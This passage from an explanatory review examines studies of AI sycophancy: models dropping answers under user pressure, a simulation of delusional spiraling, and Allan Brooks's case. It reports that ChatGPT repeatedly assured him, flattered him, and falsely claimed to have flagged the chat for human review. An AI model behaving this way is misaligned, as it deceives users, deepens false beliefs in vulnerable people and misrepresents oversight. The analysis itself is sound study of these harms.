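| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 76.2 | 49.0 | 20.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2 | 52.5 | 19.2 | 53.0 | 94.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.3 | 60.2 | 19.2 | 46.9 | 88.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2 | 37.8 | 25.8 | 59.7 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.7 | 40.9 | 13.2 | 47.3 | 84.3 |
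| Qwen3-32B | 60.7 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 47.2 | 47.2 |

GPT-5.2 almost always kept a correct answer, but it abandoned a justified "none of the above" about half the time. The suggestions were mild, and nobody insisted or claimed to be a doctor. However, the models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them easier to sway.

Some of the paper's summary figures are less reliable than the table. Guo and colleagues report that models lose far more when defending an abstention than when defending a correct answer. But their two tables list identical single-message scores for every model, which suggests they measured both losses from the same starting point. The share of abstentions that survived doesn't depend on that starting point.

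Three Qwen3 models also account for much of the average loss on correct answers. Without them, the average loss on the American medical licensing questions falls from 16.4 points to 7.6. The three models, the 8B, 14B and 32B versions, did well when they saw all the options at once. When the options were split into a series of choices, they scored about 13% on two of the question sets and about 6% on the third, close to what a model would score by tossing a coin at each of three choices (12.5%) or four (6.25%). A technical fault in the test could explain these scores as easily as eagerness to please.

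Guo and colleagues describe most of the models' behavior as "blind switching", or accepting right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. That description fits the three Qwen3 models and some very small ones. GPT-4o accepted 94% of right suggestions and 53% of wrong ones, so it could tell them apart, but not reliably.

Whether that is good enough depends on how often the user is right. If one in five of a patient's suggestions is right, then after an initial "none of the above", GPT-4o would accept a wrong diagnosis more than twice as often as the right one. With GPT-5.2, slightly more than half of the accepted suggestions would be right. GPT-5.2 accepted right suggestions almost as often as GPT-4o did, so a model can get better at rejecting wrong suggestions without rejecting many more right ones.

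### Matching the user's style

Models also adapt to how a user writes. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, took everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews and had a model play one of the speakers from the sixth turn on. They then compared the model's lines with the original ones. For length, they measured similarity as

1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)

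where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the reply and of the message before it. A 30-word reply to a ten-word message scores 0.5, and a ten-word reply scores 1.

The 16 models and three collections give 48 combinations. In 62.5% of them, the model matched the length of the previous message significantly more closely than the human speaker had, and in 79.2% it reused more of the other speaker's words.

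But half of these models had not been trained to follow instructions. The versions with that training, which are closer to the chatbots people use, generally adapted less, although they repeated names from the previous message more often than people did. Larger models also adapted slightly less. Blevins and colleagues warn that users may put more trust in a model that adapts to them as a person would, even if the model is unreliable. Matching a user's style is different from agreeing with them, but a user who trusts the model more may be slower to notice that it has gone wrong.

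### How a rational person can be misled

Some users have become convinced of extraordinary falsehoods over long conversations with chatbots. One might blame gullibility or illness. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user with neither weakness, who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are, and starts out undecided. Each round has four steps:

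1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to "safe" and a 40% chance of pointing to "dangerous".
3. With probability 1 − *π*, the chatbot reports one of the facts at random. With probability *π*, it is sycophantic and says whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up.
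4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reply either multiplies or divides her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. To become 99% sure that they are, she needs 12 more replies pointing to danger than to safety, because 1.5¹² is about 130. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this ever happening is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

A sycophantic chatbot creates a feedback loop with the user, because its replies depend on her opinion and her opinion depends on its replies. With *π* = 0.5, once she is more than 60% convinced of the falsehood, most replies support it and tend to push her further. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of *π*. The share of users who became 99% sure of the falsehood was already significantly above the level for an impartial chatbot at *π* = 0.1, and it reached half at *π* = 1, where the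 replies contain no information about vaccines. The researchers cite an estimate that *π* is between 50% and 70% for several leading models.

The chatbot only supports whatever she has just said and has no plan to persuade her of anything. Which way she goes depends on chance early in the conversation.

### Would a different chatbot remove the effect?

An impartial chatbot removes the effect almost entirely, while smaller changes only reduce it. Chandra and colleagues first tested a chatbot that states only true facts but picks the one that best supports the user's view. Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot chooses between two facts that each have a 40% chance of supporting her. At least one will support her 64% of the time (1 − 0.6² = 0.64), so she will usually hear a true fact in favor of a false belief. If the chatbot always picks facts this way, most of what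 she hears supports that belief once she is more than about 71% convinced of it.

Next, they warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and she tried to work out how sycophantic it was from its replies. This greatly lowered the rate of false certainty. The rate was still above the impartial level for *π* between 0.1 and 0.5, but it declined at higher values because constant agreement is easy to detect. The chatbot that told only the truth misled the warned user more than the one that made things up. The researchers suspect that selective truths leave fewer statistical traces.

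The user in these simulations can't ask a doctor or look anything up, so the results show what can happen when the chatbot is her only source of information. The cause in the simulations is the chatbot's tendency to agree, which Chandra and colleagues trace to training on users' approval. This tendency varies among real chatbots. An article from McGill University describes a test in which researchers played out 16 delusional scenarios of 12 turns each with eight models, and some models protected the user better than others.

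Yao relies on Chandra's simulation for the idea of "structural drift". But the simulated drift almost disappears when the chatbot is impartial, so it isn't structural in the sense of persisting despite better training.

Yao attributes drift to the transcript. The model guesses what the user wants beyond the literal words, its guesses stay in the context, and later guesses build on them. In Yao's example, an exhausted user refuses to write a report due the next morning. The model treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write it, and finally cites the user's replies as evidence that they want to continue. Yao concludes that drift can slow but never reverse unless someone clears the context, because text stays in the transcript even after it is corrected.

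This claim is too strong, because in Serval's counting test the model recovered from a wrong number that was still in the transcript. Yao acknowledges that the framework is qualitative and untested in controlled experiments.

The two accounts also lead to different remedies. Yao's drift builds up in the model's context, so a new conversation would end it. Chandra's chatbot reacts only to what the user has just said, and the user's belief builds up instead. The user would take that false belief into a new conversation, where a sycophantic chatbot would start supporting it again.

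### A book written with a model

A person can also lose their grip on ordinary work. Kaluzhsky and Efirov (2026), in *Semantic Drift and the Stability of Operator Control*, describe a two-month experiment in which an operator and a reasoning model wrote a book of 14 chapters and about 120,000 words. The operator could write as much or as little as they liked:

| Chapter | Operator's input (tokens) | Model's output (tokens) | Similarity to the operator's plan | Operator's awareness (out of 5) |
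|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,800 | 7,200 | 0.88 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 3,900 | 8,900 | 0.42 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 2,800 | 11,400 | 0.26 | 2.1 |
| 14 | 700 | 22,400 | 0.03 | 1.0 |

The operator didn't notice the drift until chapter 6, when similarity to the plan had already fallen by more than two-thirds. Kaluzhsky and Efirov say the fluent text kept the operator feeling in control. In a comparison where the operator always wrote 5,000 tokens per chapter, similarity fell more slowly but still ended at 0.05. The researchers conclude that the operator's declining effort wasn't the main cause of the drift.

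These numbers deserve little weight. The paper doesn't name the model, and it puts the drop below its warning threshold of 0.35 at chapter 4 in the text but at chapter 5 in the table. Its main measure, a coefficient of operator control, is based on the operator's share of the words, so it falls automatically when the operator writes less. The published values also don't match the published formula, which gives at most 0.020 for chapter 14, while the table lists 0.0266. The paper is still a plausible account of one project in which the person supplied less and less of the direction and noticed late.

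### Fifty reality checks

There is better evidence about drift in what people believe. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses about 390,000 messages from conversations in which users developed delusions, often that the chatbot was conscious. The users endorsed a delusion in 15.3% of their messages and the chatbots in 28.6% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influences the other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which the chatbot doesn't influence the user. Because the logs come only from conversations that went badly, we can't use them to estimate how common such conversations are. A better fit is also weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment would be.

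The best-documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory and that the world's safety depended on him. The conversation lasted 300 hours over 21 days. Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, but it reassured him every time, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

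Brooks tried to correct the conversation's course, which is the user's role in the argument for human re-anchoring. He noticed that something might be wrong and said so. But he asked the same model, in a conversation full of its earlier assurances, and he had no independent way to judge the mathematics.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the full exchange with Brooks's permission. It runs to more than a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT continued to mislead Brooks even after he had seen through the delusion. When Brooks demanded that it report itself, ChatGPT claimed to have flagged the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do.

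Adler also ran the exchange through automatic classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT to detect this kind of behaviour. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers found "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks and praise for his uniqueness in more than 90%. So software could have flagged the problem while Brooks was still convinced. OpenAI's support staff did not help either. When Brooks wrote to them about the psychological harm, they replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him.

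Brooks became less certain when he warned government authorities about the dangers ChatGPT claimed he had found and nobody answered. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he fully stopped believing the claims when he took them to Google's Gemini, which hadn't taken part in the three weeks of conversation and eventually told him they weren't possible. Brooks accepted the second system's correction, although Yao predicts that deeply involved users will dismiss what such a system tells them.

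OpenAI has since said that the exchange involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it has improved how the model responds to people in distress. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks is now suing the company. According to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), Adler doesn't consider such problems "intrinsic to AI" and suggests, among other measures, that chatbots nudge users to end long sessions and start new ones. If nothing carried over from the old chat, Brooks could have asked for a reality check without weeks of the model's agreement in the chat history, though a new chat wouldn't have changed what he already believed.
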